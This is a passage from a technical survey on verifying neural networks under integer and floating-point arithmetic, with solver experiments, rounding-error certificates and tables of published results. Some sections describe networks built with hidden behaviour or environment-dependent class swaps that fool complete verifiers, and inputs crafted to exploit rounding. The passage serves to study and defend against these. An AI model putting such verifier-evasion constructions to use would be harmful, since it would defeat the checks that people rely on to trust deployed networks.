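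All these queries take time proportional to the size of the diagram, but the diagram for a whole network can be exponentially large. The hard part of verification is then compiling the network into a diagram, which is worthwhile if the diagram turns out to be small enough and there are many queries to answer.

### When real numbers return

The Boolean encoding requires inputs with finitely many values. 8-bit images meet this requirement because a few Boolean variables can represent each pixel. Jia and Rinard also round pixels to coarser steps of up to 2ε. A change of at most ε then moves a pixel by at most one step, which leaves very few values for the solver to check.

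With continuous inputs, each neuron in the first layer divides the input space along a flat boundary, and the network's output is constant within each resulting region. Verification then combines geometry in the first layer with Boolean logic in the rest. Kim and Luedtke mention a 2023 method by Ivashchenko and others, which encloses all possible outputs in sets described by linear constraints.

Rounding can matter again in such a network. Suppose a first-layer neuron has weights +1, +1, −1 and −1 and receives the inputs 1, 2⁻²⁵, 1 and 2⁻²⁶. The exact sum is 2⁻²⁶, so the neuron should output +1. If the terms are added from left to right in single precision, 1 + 2⁻²⁵ rounds to 1, subtracting 1 leaves 0, and the final sum is −2⁻²⁶, so the neuron outputs −1. The rounding error changes the output of the sign function by 2, the largest possible amount, but would change the output of a ReLU by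 only 2⁻²⁶.

Many practical networks are only partly binarised. They might keep real weights in some layers, or use batch normalisation where no sign function follows, which prevents folding it into a threshold. SMT solvers are a natural choice for these networks, and Yang and colleagues cite such a method by Guy Amir and others. But the user must specify the arithmetic for the remaining real parts, as for any other network.

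Networks of logic gates remove even the counting that a binarised neuron does. Each unit takes two bits and applies one of the 16 possible Boolean operations, such as "and" or "exclusive or". During training, each unit computes a real-valued mixture of these operations, and afterwards the engineer keeps only the one with the greatest weight. Only the final network is a Boolean circuit, so a proof about it doesn't apply to the mixture. A SAT encoding needs at most four short clauses per gate, compared with thousands for a binarised neuron with 100 inputs. If the network scores each class by how many of that class's gates output 1, the encoding must still count those gates to compare the scores. A simple encoding doesn't guarantee quick answers, since 3SAT formulas, which can be hard to solve, are also made of "and", "or" and "not".

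### The price in accuracy

In the verification competition's traffic-sign benchmark, the purely binary model is less accurate than the two models that keep some real-valued parameters. It classifies 81.54% of German traffic signs correctly, compared with 96.45% and 95.28% for the other two, and a robustness proof would not correct its errors. The models also differ in architecture and image size, so one can't attribute the whole gap of about 14 percentage points to the arithmetic.

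## Solver experiments on quantised and floating-point networks

A unit in a binarised network has two possible outputs, a unit in an 8-bit network has 256, and a single-precision number has about four billion possible bit patterns. A SAT solver can in principle reason exactly about any of these, since all are patterns of bits. Bit-exact verification turns every multiplication, addition, rounding and overflow into constraints on bits, so its proofs apply to the deployed function. The main obstacle is the size of the resulting formulas.

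### Arithmetic as constraints on bits

The fixed-point unit from the first section has weights 3 and −2, bias 7, division by 8 and outputs limited to between 0 and 15. For the inputs 50 and 20, the sum is 117, or 1110101 in binary. Dividing by 8 and rounding down deletes the last three bits and leaves 1110, which is 14. This step adds no work for the solver, but clamping the result to the output range requires a comparison and a choice between three cases.

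Most of the formula comes from additions. As in addition by hand, each position combines two digits and a carry. The result bit is 1 if an odd number of the three are 1, which takes eight clauses to encode. The next carry is 1 if at least two of the three are 1, which takes six. Multiplying by a fixed weight also uses shifts and additions. For example, 3x is x plus x shifted one place to the left.

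Sums also need more bits than the numbers being added. The sum of n products of k-bit numbers needs about 2k + log₂(n) + 1 bits, which is 23 for a 6-bit layer with 784 inputs. At up to 14 clauses per bit, adding one product takes up to 23 × 14 = 322 clauses. A layer with 64 units has about 50,000 products, so the additions alone take roughly 16 million clauses before any simplification.

A linear-programming solver needs only 64 equations for the same layer and can cancel x from (x + 1) − x in one step, whereas a SAT solver has to derive the result from the individual carries. Bit-exact verification is therefore slower in practice, even though Alsmann and colleagues proved that the worst-case complexity class is the same for linear specifications. Henzinger and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which dropping the lowest bit of every variable halved the average running time.

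### Smaller formulas for quantised networks

Henzinger and colleagues shrink the formula in three ways, two of which rely on interval bounds for every unit. Suppose the first input of the example unit lies between 49 and 51 and the second between 19 and 21. The sum then lies between 112 and 122, and dividing it gives 14 or 15, so the encoding can omit clamping, which has no effect. The sum also fits into 8 bits instead of the 14 that the general formula allows for two 6-bit inputs. The third technique reuses multiplications. If an input has weight 3 in one unit and 6 in another, the encoding multiplies by 3 once and shifts the result.

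The experiments tested the local robustness of a 6-bit network with 52,650 parameters on handwritten digits and Fashion-MNIST clothing images. The table shows the share of queries solved with the previous encoding and the new one, using the same SAT solver for both.

| ε | Digits: previous | Digits: new | Clothing: previous | Clothing: new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.9% | 100% | 50.6% | 87.4% |
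| 2 | 20.2% | 94.9% | 7.8% | 81.1% |
| 3 | 2.1% | 74.0% | 2.3% | 62.8% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 55.7% | 0% | 40.9% |

Henzinger and colleagues report a speed-up of more than three orders of magnitude, but part of it comes from a newer SAT solver. On the digits, changing only the solver cut the median time from 8,803 to 2,798 seconds, and adding the new encoding cut it to 5 seconds, a further factor of about 560. The gain from the encoding may be larger, because the medians exclude timeouts and the new encoding solved many harder queries.

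Nearly all of the improvement came from simplifying the clamps. The method solved 318 digit queries with everything enabled, 88 without the simplified clamps, 315 without the narrower variables, and 316 without the reused multiplications.

### Integer programming for quantised networks

Integer programming avoids splitting numbers into bits. To express that y is x/8 rounded down, it is enough to require that y is a whole number and

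8y ≤ x ≤ 8y + 7.

Binary variables can express the clamp, much as they do for a ReLU. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes its encoding as sound and complete, and as the first to reduce verifying quantised networks to integer linear constraints.

When the solver relaxes y to a fraction to compute bounds, y can be wrong by at most 7/8 of a step. That error is small for an activation with 256 levels, but a single step is the whole range of a binarised neuron. Rounding should therefore affect this relaxation less when activations have more bits, whereas bit-vector formulas grow with every bit. However, most off-the-shelf integer-programming solvers calculate in floating point and tolerate tiny constraint violations, so a sound encoding does not by itself guarantee a sound answer.

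### Software verifiers on networks written in C

Floating-point addition needs a larger circuit than integer addition, because the circuit must compare exponents, shift one number, add, shift back and round. General software verifiers already model these steps, since they are built to find bugs in C programs. One could therefore write a network as a C program and give it to such a tool. Edoardo Manino and colleagues tested this in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (October 2025, since updated).

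One benchmark contains 912 C programs, each with a property to check. Of these, 115 concern a single mathematical or activation function, 86 a single small layer, and 711 a whole network with up to 170,000 parameters. One task is to check whether SoftSign, the activation function x/(1 + |x|), ever decreases as x increases. Over the reals it never does, but in single precision it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x ≈ 15.000003, because 1 + |x| rounds up there.

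The properties are true in 450 tasks and false in 462. For functions of one number, Manino and colleagues determined the answer by trying every single-precision input. For another 331 tasks, taken from the neural network verification competition, they replayed the known counterexamples on the C code and dropped two tasks where none worked. They had to rely on real-valued verifiers for the 125 competition tasks labelled true, so some of those labels could be wrong for the C program.

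Eight verifiers had 15 minutes of processor time per task. All the researchers help develop one of them, ESBMC, but they ran its 2024 competition version unchanged. The last two columns give the results after the researchers added source code from MUSL, a C library, for the mathematical functions.

| Tool | True properties proved | False properties detected | Wrong answers | No answer | With MUSL: correct | With MUSL: wrong |
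|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 66 | 305 | 121 | 420 | 354 | 25 |
| ESBMC | 76 | 86 | 0 | 750 | 147 | 3 |
| Pinaka | 44 | 71 | 82 | 715 | 123 | 5 |
| PeSCo | 24 | 25 | 10 | 853 | 46 | 45 |
| CPAChecker | 18 | 19 | 0 | 875 | 46 | 17 |
| UAutomizer | 9 | 27 | 12 | 864 | 0 | 0 |
| 2LS | 12 | 2 | 0 | 898 | 0 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 6 | 3 | 0 | 903 | 0 | 0 |

No tool proved more than 76 of the 450 true properties. Of the 225 wrong answers without MUSL, 215 were false alarms, in which a tool reported a violation that didn't exist. The other ten were false proofs, all from PeSCo.

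Many of CBMC's false alarms arose because it lacked definitions of functions such as tanh and allowed them to return almost any number. The C99 standard also leaves the accuracy of these functions to each library, so a network's C code doesn't fully determine its deployed function until someone chooses a library. Adding definitions from the MUSL library reduced wrong answers across all tools from 225 to 95, but it also reduced correct answers from 793 to 716, because there was more code to analyse and three tools stopped giving any answers. PeSCo's false proofs rose to 27. The study's abstract reports "no visible improvements", which seems too harsh for CBMC and Pinaka. CORE-MATH, a library with formally verified algorithms, gave similar totals of 718 correct and 103 wrong answers.

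The tools could not verify most whole networks. In one family of networks, ESBMC could prove properties only of the smallest members, which have about 70 parameters. CBMC solved 80 of the 296 tasks with control networks from the competition, and no other tool solved any.

The benchmark has at least exposed bugs. The 2023 version of ESBMC gives 295 wrong answers on it, 210 of them false proofs. Manino and colleagues traced the jump in false proofs to a faulty implementation of a general proof technique. Nobody had noticed the fault before they released an earlier version of the benchmark. The 2024 version of ESBMC makes no errors. The 2025 version solves more tasks (231) but gives ten false proofs, and the 2026 version again makes no errors but solves only 114.

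### Leaving a margin for rounding

It takes less computation to prove a slightly stronger property of the real-valued function and bound the rounding error separately. If the deployed output is always within E of the real-valued output, and the real-valued output is always at least t + E, then the deployed output is at least t.

This is enough to settle a case from the first section, g(x) = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) for x between 0 and 1000. Single-precision numbers between 512 and 1024 are 2⁻¹⁴ apart, so rounding x + 1 changes it by at most 2⁻¹⁵, or about 0.00003. The subtraction adds very little further error. Since g is exactly 1 over the reals, its deployed value is well above 1/2 for every x in this range.

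For larger networks, numerical analysts have a standard error model. If nothing overflows, each operation returns the exact result times (1 + δ), where δ is at most u in size, plus a minute error for products very close to zero. In single precision, u is 2⁻²⁴. Apart from those minute errors, a sum of n products is then wrong by at most

γₙ = (1 + u)ⁿ − 1

times the sum of the products' absolute values. For 784 inputs, γₙ is about 0.00005. The bound holds in whatever order the machine adds the products, so one proof covers many deployed functions. In half precision, where u is 2⁻¹¹, γₙ is about 3.5 for 3,072 inputs, and the error bound is larger than any possible value of the sum.

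### Three claims about rounding

The verifier rounds its own calculations too, so "sound with respect to rounding" can refer to three different claims:

- The verifier's own rounding errors can't make its bounds wrong.
- The bounds hold for the real-valued function.
- The bounds hold for the deployed function.

PyRAT's sound mode, which rounds all bounds outwards, is designed to establish the first two claims. Lemesle and colleagues describe it as sound with respect to real arithmetic, but don't claim that it covers the deployed function. At x = 2²⁴, for example, g equals 1 in real arithmetic, but the single-precision program returns 0. Szász and colleagues separate the second claim from the third when they distinguish theoretical from practical soundness. A bit-vector solver can establish the third without the second, because its proof doesn't cover real arithmetic.

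Even a formally verified verifier may provide only the first two. Tobler and colleagues built one in Dafny, a programming language with built-in support for proving programs correct, and describe it in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025). A margin is the winning class's score minus another class's score, and the certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L for each margin. Moving the input by a distance d changes the margin by at most L·d. If every margin at an image exceeds its L·ε, the network assigns the same class to every input within distance ε of that image. Once the program has computed the constants, it can check each image with a few multiplications and comparisons.

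The hard part is computing L without underestimating it. L depends on each weight matrix's spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The square root of the sum of the squared entries is never smaller than this norm, but it is often much larger. For the 2-by-2 identity matrix, whose spectral norm is 1, it gives 1.414. Tobler and colleagues tighten the estimate by repeatedly multiplying a matrix by its own transpose, which squares the norm each time, and taking roots at the end. For the identity matrix, one round reduces the estimate to 1.189 and twelve rounds to 1.0001.

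They do all this in exact fractions, so rounding errors cannot invalidate the certifier's bounds. The proof still assumes that the network runs in real arithmetic.

### Certificates for floating-point execution

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, extends this certifier to the third claim. The deployed function has no useful Lipschitz constant, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. Murray therefore keeps the real-valued constant and requires

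deployed margin at x − L·ε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0.

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at the image x itself, and E₂ bounds it for every input within ε of x. Subtracting E₁ from the deployed margin at x gives a lower limit on the real-valued margin there. Subtracting L·ε then gives a limit on the real-valued margin for any input within ε of x, and subtracting E₂ gives one for the deployed network. If the deployed margin at x is 2, L·ε is 1.5 and each error is at most 0.1, the deployed margin is at least 0.3 for every input within ε of x, so the certificate is valid.

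The certifier calculates the errors layer by layer. If D is the largest possible deviation after one layer, the deviation after the next is at most αD + β, where α is slightly larger than the next layer's spectral norm and β covers that layer's rounding. Before using this formula, the certifier checks that no input in the region can cause an overflow.

The theorem covers fully connected networks whose activation functions cause no rounding, which includes ReLU but not sigmoid. It also assumes that the machine rounds each operation separately to the nearest number it can represent. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a program that checks mathematical proofs, taking some standard facts about spectral norms as axioms. He used AI tools to develop the proofs. This is less of a concern than usual because Rocq checks every step, but people still have to check the definitions and axioms. The certifier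 itself is an unverified Python program of about 2,000 lines.

The table gives the share of test inputs certified for single-precision networks. ε measures Euclidean distance over the whole input, so 0.3 on a digit corresponds to changing all 784 pixels by about 0.01 each. The results in the last column use an additional double-precision run to measure part of the rounding error instead of assuming the worst case.

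| Task | ε | Real arithmetic | Single precision | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.3 | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS (particle physics) | 0.1 | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 characters | 0.3 | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 characters | 0.3 | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

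Covering the deployed function causes little loss except on CIFAR-10. The network for 62 characters has the same architecture as the CIFAR-10 network but loses only about one percentage point, so network size doesn't explain the larger loss on CIFAR-10. The rounding bound grows with the size of the whole input, while L·ε grows only with ε. The size of the input is about 207 times ε on CIFAR-10, compared with 35 times for the 62 characters.

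The HIGGS network has about 4.2 million weights, far more than the networks in the bit-exact experiments. Preparing each network took up to about three minutes, and certifying an input then took between 2 and 8 milliseconds on a laptop, excluding the measurements. Computing the spectral norms for CIFAR-10 took 19.5 seconds, compared with tens of hours in exact fractions. The certifier also rejected every false certificate that Murray had found in tests of the older certifier, but it certified no inputs in half precision.

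ERAN, an older verifier, also accounts for floating-point execution, but it adds a rounding allowance to every product in its analysis. In its single-precision configuration, the share of images that were both correctly classified and verified was 90.46% on MNIST and at most 0.02% on each of the other four image sets. Murray's basic method reached 95.17% on MNIST and between 17% and 78% on the others, even though it had to cover a larger region around each image than ERAN did.

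Mixed-integer programming can also be made sound for floating-point execution if the constraints allow for rounding. According to Murray, FMIPVerify does this with intervals of real numbers. Its published experiments used images of digits and clothing reduced to 7 by 7 pixels, with networks about a tenth the size of Murray's.

### When the order of operations is unknown

The order of addition rarely matters in an integer network, because integer addition is exact as long as the register is wide enough for every partial sum. Under that condition, a bit-exact proof of a quantised network remains valid on hardware that adds the products in a different order.

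In floating point, a bit-exact proof covers only the order of operations written in the C code. If the compiler or the hardware changes that order, the program computes a function that the software verifier never analysed. Murray's error bound holds for every order of adding the same products, though his Rocq proof covers only sequential addition. The bound doesn't cover convolution algorithms that compute different products, or accelerators that keep intermediate results in another precision.

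The experiments provide no evidence about such hardware. Murray ran his networks one operation at a time on a laptop processor and avoided TensorFlow, a common machine-learning library, because it replaces very small numbers with zero. Jia and Rinard had warned in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that users who want sound results have few options, especially if they deploy accelerated implementations. To apply any of these floating-point proofs to a graphics processor, users would need to know that its arithmetic satisfies the proof's assumptions, and the manufacturer may not publish the details needed to check this.

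## The same network under two arithmetics: comparisons and constructed counterexamples

Most verifiers prove properties of the real-valued function, but users run the deployed one. Bit-exact verification and rounding margins are needed only if a verdict about the first can be wrong for the second. The most direct test is to verify one network under both arithmetics and compare the answers. Researchers have also constructed cases in which the answers differ drastically. These cases prove that a verdict can change, but not that this happens often.

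### A digit classifier at five bit widths

In *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?*, Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner (2019) made this comparison for a classifier of handwritten digits with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units. They trained it in floating point and converted it to fixed-point versions with 6 to 10 bits. For each of 300 test images, they checked whether changing every pixel by up to one grey level (two for a third of the images) could change the class. They used Reluplex for the real-valued function and a bit-exact solver for each quantised version. Every method produced an answer within the time limit for 244 of the images. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of images.

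| Bits | Robust under both | Robust only over the reals | Robust only when quantised | Robust under neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 162 | 61 | 8 | 13 |
| 7 | 207 | 16 | 4 | 17 |
| 8 | 216 | 7 | 1 | 20 |
| 9 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 222 | 1 | 1 | 20 |

Images that are robust only over the reals are the dangerous cases, because a user would rely on a proof that does not hold for the deployed network. At 8 bits, a common width in practice, 7 of the 223 images with a real-valued proof (about 3%) were not robust once the network was quantised.

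The 61 cases at 6 bits are less alarming than they look, because the 6-bit network classified only 73.4% of the unmodified images correctly, compared with 94.7% for the original network. If "robust" also requires the right class, as the figures suggest, the 6-bit network misclassified at least 52 of the 61 images before any pixel was changed, and running it once on each image would have revealed these errors.

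Counterexamples didn't always carry over either. At 10 bits, 20 images were vulnerable under both arithmetics, but for four of them the counterexample that Reluplex found did not work on the quantised network.

Giacobbe and colleagues also ran a gradient-based attack directly on the quantised networks. At 8 bits, the attack missed two vulnerable images, whereas proofs about the real-valued network were wrong about the quantised one for seven images. The attack was therefore the more accurate guide in this experiment, even though it cannot prove that an image is robust.

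These rates come from one small network and may not apply to others. The 56 images without a complete set of answers could include many borderline cases, whose answers are the most likely to change. Reluplex also calculates in floating point, so a few of its answers about real arithmetic may be wrong.

### More bits can make a true property false

A property that holds at 7 bits can fail at 9, even though the 9-bit network is closer to the original, because rounding can land above the exact value at one precision and below it at another. With ties rounded up, 5/16 rounds to 1/2 with one fractional bit, to 1/4 with two, and to 3/8 with three. If a network's decision depends on whether this number exceeds 0.3, the rounded number is above the threshold with one bit, below it with two, and above it again with three.

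Giacobbe and colleagues found the same pattern in the digit classifier, where some images were robust at 7 bits but vulnerable at 9 and 10. An earlier version of their paper shows an altered digit that the floating-point network classifies as a 3, the 9-bit network as a 7, and the 8-bit and 7-bit networks as a 3. A proof of robustness at one bit width therefore doesn't guarantee robustness at any other width, higher or lower.

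They also examined a network that predicts students' maths scores on a scale from 0 to 100. The property limits how much the predictions can differ for two students who are identical except for gender. The largest possible difference was 15 points at 9 and 10 bits, 16 at 8 bits, and 21 at 6 and 7 bits. A limit of 18 points would therefore hold at 8 bits but not at 7. One could not have detected this from the average prediction error, which stayed between 4.1 and 4.6 points and was largest at 10 bits.

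### Inputs that break certified properties

In floating point the rounding errors are much smaller, but so are some of the margins. If a classifier is robust at one image and puts another in a different class, the first image can be changed gradually into the second. Each image along the way has a worst-case margin, which is the smallest lead that the original class has anywhere in that image's allowed region. Over the reals this margin changes continuously from positive to negative, so for some image it is positive but smaller than any rounding error. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard prove that such images exist for every continuous network that is robust somewhere and doesn't put all inputs in one class.

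They then looked for such images in practice, using two small convolutional networks, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10, and MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming. For 32 images from each dataset, they adjusted the brightness until the verifier's proof only just succeeded. They then searched for a violation of the certified property in five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch. The table shows how often they found one.

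| Implementation | MNIST, of 32 | CIFAR-10, of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Processor, default method | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd method | 7 | 25 |

The total is 82 violations in 320 attempts. All five implementations compute the same function over the reals, so the differences between the rows come from rounding and from chance in the search. The Winograd method is faster than the others but has larger rounding errors, and it had the most violations.

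These rates are weak evidence about ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard chose the brightness to make the margins as small as possible. It is also unclear how many of the certificates were true over the reals, since MIPVerify's solver also uses floating-point arithmetic.

An incomplete verifier, CROWN, did better on the same MNIST network, proving robustness for 29 of the 32 original images but none of the 32 adjusted ones. CROWN's bounds are loose, so it can't prove a property that barely holds, and this looseness acted as an accidental safety margin. Jia and Rinard could break CROWN's certificates only with a network they had constructed for the purpose.

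### Errors inside a complete verifier

Rounding errors don't have to be small. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds back to 2⁵³, so the order of addition can decide the result:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1.

Both expressions equal 1 over the reals. If the class a network outputs depends on this number, changing the order of addition can change the class, even when the real-valued margin is large.

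Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that MIPVerify can make this error. The verifier passes its constraints to a general-purpose solver, which may add their terms in an order that the user cannot see or control. Zombori et al. tested three solvers on small networks designed to provoke the error. For the simplest design, all three wrongly reported that no counterexample exists, under every setting tried.

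They repeated the test on an MNIST classifier to which they had added hidden behaviour. For every test image, the altered network misclassified at least one input within the allowed distance, so the correct share of non-robust images was 100%. MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the unaltered network.

In this case the deployed program's behaviour matched the real-valued function, and the verifier's result was wrong for both. A verifier that rounds its bounds outwards, as PyRAT does in its sound mode, would avoid this mistake.

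### Correct bounds on the wrong function

Outward rounding still does not guarantee that a verifier's bounds contain the program's output, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity proved in 2025. Suppose a verifier evaluates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ by subtracting first. It gets 0 without error, adds 1, and reports that the output lies in [1, 1], which is correct over the reals. But a program that adds the 1 first returns 0, which lies outside the bounds.

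If the verifier had followed the program's order of operations, outward rounding would have placed 2⁵³ + 1 between 2⁵³ and 2⁵³ + 2, and the result between 0 and 2, a range that contains both answers. The verifier must therefore use the program's order and precision, or cover every possible order and precision.

Szász and colleagues also tested well-known verifiers on networks whose behaviour depends on the environment where they run. Such a network can classify normally on one machine and swap its classes on another. All the verifiers missed the abnormal behaviour, although several compute bounds that are provably correct for the real-valued function. This matters most to someone who receives a network from an untrusted source, because a valid proof over the reals doesn't rule out behaviour that appears only after deployment.

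### When the hardware chooses the order

So far each program has had one order of operations, even if that order wasn't available to the verifier. Parallel hardware can split a long sum differently from run to run, so Szász and colleagues treat the deployed function's output as a set of possible values. For example, the numbers 2⁵³, 1 and −2⁵³ can be added in three ways, depending on which pair is added first. Two of these give 1 and the other gives 0, so the set is {0, 1}. Ten numbers can be added pairwise in more than 34 million ways, although most sums take only a few distinct values and real hardware uses only some of the orders.

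The best-documented recent examples are language models, whose computed values can change with the load on the server. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes this to GPU routines that split their sums differently depending on how many requests are batched together. This affects matrix multiplication, attention and normalisation, and the differences carry through to later layers and tokens.

Fixing the batch size helps on one device but not across devices. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), a single device usually guarantees repeatable results, but two generations of hardware may select different routines. Tensor cores, the units in Nvidia's graphics processors that multiply matrices, also cause differences. They cut off some low-order digits during addition instead of rounding to the nearest number, and the details vary between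 generations. Nvidia has not officially documented this behaviour, so a verifier's author would have to infer it from experiments.

More precise arithmetic reduces the variation but does not remove it. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) notes that engineers can run sensitive steps such as attention scores in single precision even when the weights are 16-bit, but that this gives no theoretical guarantee.

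Jia and Rinard suggest a way to reduce the set of outputs to one. Suppose every activation is a multiple of some step s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁. The exact sum of products is then a multiple of s₀s₁. If the implementation's total error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact value. For example, if s₀s₁ = 0.01 and the error is below 0.004, a computed sum of 3.2735 means the exact value is 3.27. Every order of addition then gives the same answer. The method requires a quantised network, and the user still has to prove the error bound.

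### What counts as a counterexample

The verification competition's organisers must decide whether a submitted counterexample is valid, and the answer can depend on who computes the network's output. In previous years they allowed a small tolerance on each constraint. Ladner and colleagues explain that this changed the problem, because a property could be true as written but false once the tolerance relaxed the constraints. One tool could then prove the property while another submitted a counterexample, and both answers would count as correct under the rules.

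For 2026 the organisers introduced a stricter rule. The submitted input must satisfy the input constraints exactly. They run the network on it in a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a standard program for executing networks, and check the output against the specification.

- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof gets a penalty.
- If the output violates the property only when the organisers allow an error of 10⁻⁴, the tool still gets full points. But the result doesn't count against tools that claimed a proof.

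This protects a correct proof from a counterexample that exists only because of the tolerance. However, it means that verifiers, which mostly reason about real numbers, are scored against one floating-point program. For the small network g from the first section, a verifier can correctly prove over the reals that g(x) ≥ 1/2 for every x ≥ 0. If another tool submits x = 2²⁴ and the reference program computes 0, the verifier loses 150 points. Conversely, a counterexample that is valid over the reals counts as incorrect if the reference program's output is too far off.

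Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the rule has limits, since a counterexample very close to the boundary may be classified differently depending on how the network is executed. Fixing which software is used makes the competition's results reproducible, but it "cannot provide an implementation-independent notion of validity" for such cases. A borderline case has a definite answer over the real numbers, which exact arithmetic could in principle determine, but it has no answer for the deployed function until someone specifies the deployment.

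### Do different prompts always produce different states?

A language model can be almost certainly injective over the reals but certainly not injective in finite precision. When the model reads a prompt, it computes a list of numbers at the last token, called the last-token state, and uses it to predict the next token. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different prompts almost surely lead to different last-token states. If so, a stored state contains enough information to identify the user's text, which matters for privacy.

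In their proof, Nikolaou and colleagues fix two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their states as a function of the model's weights. The model's operations must be real-analytic, meaning that each equals a power series near every point. The activation function GELU meets this condition, but ReLU does not because it has a corner at 0. A real-analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero, such as a curve in a plane. Nikolaou and colleagues describe weights for which the two states differ, so the distance is not zero everywhere. Weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution therefore have probability zero of making the two states equal.

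Training preserves this property. Each gradient descent step can stretch or bend the space of possible weights, but except on a set of measure zero it doesn't flatten a region with volume into one without. The probability of equal states is therefore still zero after any finite number of steps. A model with a limited context accepts only finitely many prompts, so the result extends from one pair of prompts to all pairs. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (2025) extends the theorem to the states in each layer.

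The argument fails in finite precision. A machine can store only finitely many settings of the weights, so an exceptional setting can have positive probability. Counting also shows that some collisions (pairs of prompts with the same state) are unavoidable. The last-token state of the language model Llama-3.1-8B consists of 4,096 numbers, so at 16 bits each there are at most 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible states. The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are more than 2⁶⁷⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 4,000 tokens, well within the length the model accepts. Some of these prompts must therefore share a state. With 32-bit numbers, the same happens at 8,000 tokens.

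Such a pair may still never turn up in practice. Nikolaou and colleagues searched for collisions in six models, using 100,000 prompts from sources such as Wikipedia and collections of code. They compared about 5 billion pairs and found none closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶. The smallest distance in the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B was 0.62. They also took ten prompts with especially similar states, extended each by every token in the vocabulary, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model. Again they found no collisions.

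These tests ran on an ordinary graphics processor, so they are evidence about deployed functions, whereas the theorem is about exact arithmetic and exact training. For the sampled prompts, the tests show that the states differ by far more than typical rounding errors. They can't establish the property for all prompts, because the counting argument shows that it doesn't hold for all of them.

Quantising the weights to 8 or 4 bits produced no collisions in the tests either. Nikolaou and colleagues write that it more than doubled the smallest distance, but their figures show increases by factors between about 1.5 and 5, which are still evidence against collisions. However, they quantised only the weights. Storing the states in 4 bits would leave far fewer possible values and could produce different results.

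Prompts seem to remain recoverable after quantisation, at least when they are short. Nikolaou and colleagues also present an algorithm that reconstructs a prompt from the states at all its positions. It tries possible tokens one position at a time until the computed state matches the stored one. They prove that it tolerates errors smaller than half the distance between the closest candidates. On two models with 4-bit weights, it recovered all 50 test prompts of ten tokens each. A claim that two states differ can carry over to the deployed function if it specifies a minimum difference, since without one, rounding could make the states equal.

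### How often verdicts change

One could object that most of these cases are artificial, because the researchers chose the weights or inputs to produce a failure, and a trained network normally has margins much larger than its rounding errors. Zombori and colleagues provide some evidence for this. They changed every weight of the unaltered MNIST classifier at random by up to one part in a million, more than ten times the error from rounding a weight to single precision, and MIPVerify's verdict stayed the same for every test image. With changes of up to one part in a thousand, the share of non-robust images fell from 4.38% to 4.37%. The same random changes also defended against the networks they had constructed, because those networks rely on a precise cancellation between large numbers.

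For language models, *Stochastic CHAOS* reports that reordering usually changes results by only a few units in the last digit. If the program always picks the highest-scoring token, most such changes don't affect its choice.

The reply is weaker for low bit widths, as the comparison by Giacobbe and colleagues shows, and it doesn't help against an adversary, who can search for the rare cases. An informal margin doesn't solve the problem either. Jia and Rinard point out that verifying robustness for ε = 0.1 and then claiming it only for 0.09999 guarantees nothing, because an unsound verifier's error can be much larger than the difference. A margin guarantees robustness only when combined with a proven bound on the rounding error, as in the certificates of the previous section.

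A good estimate of how often verdicts change would need ordinary trained networks and a random sample of the inputs they receive in use. Networks small enough for bit-exact verification would allow a direct count, as in the experiment with the digit classifier. For larger networks, researchers could compare the real-valued margin of each property with a proven rounding bound. Verdicts whose margin exceeds the bound can't change, so the share that remains is an upper limit on the rate. Attacks on several implementations would give a lower limit.

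Murray's certificates already provide such upper limits for individual networks in single precision. With the additional measurements, the shares certified for the two functions differed by 0.09 percentage points on MNIST and about 13 on CIFAR-10, so the true rate for the CIFAR-10 network could be anywhere from zero to about 13%. The competition's organisers could gather more data with little extra work by rerunning the submitted counterexamples on several runtimes and processors and counting how many changed classification.

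## Case studies of properties proved, and of properties left out

A verifier can prove only the properties that someone has specified, even if it models exactly the function that a program runs. Researchers have proved properties that cover the inputs near a given input, every state of a controller, pairs of inputs, or pairs of networks. What a property covers affects how hard it is to prove and how much a user can conclude from the proof.

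### The neighbourhood of one input

Local robustness has the narrowest scope. For a given input c, it requires that

for every x within distance ε of c, class(f(x)) = class(f(c)).

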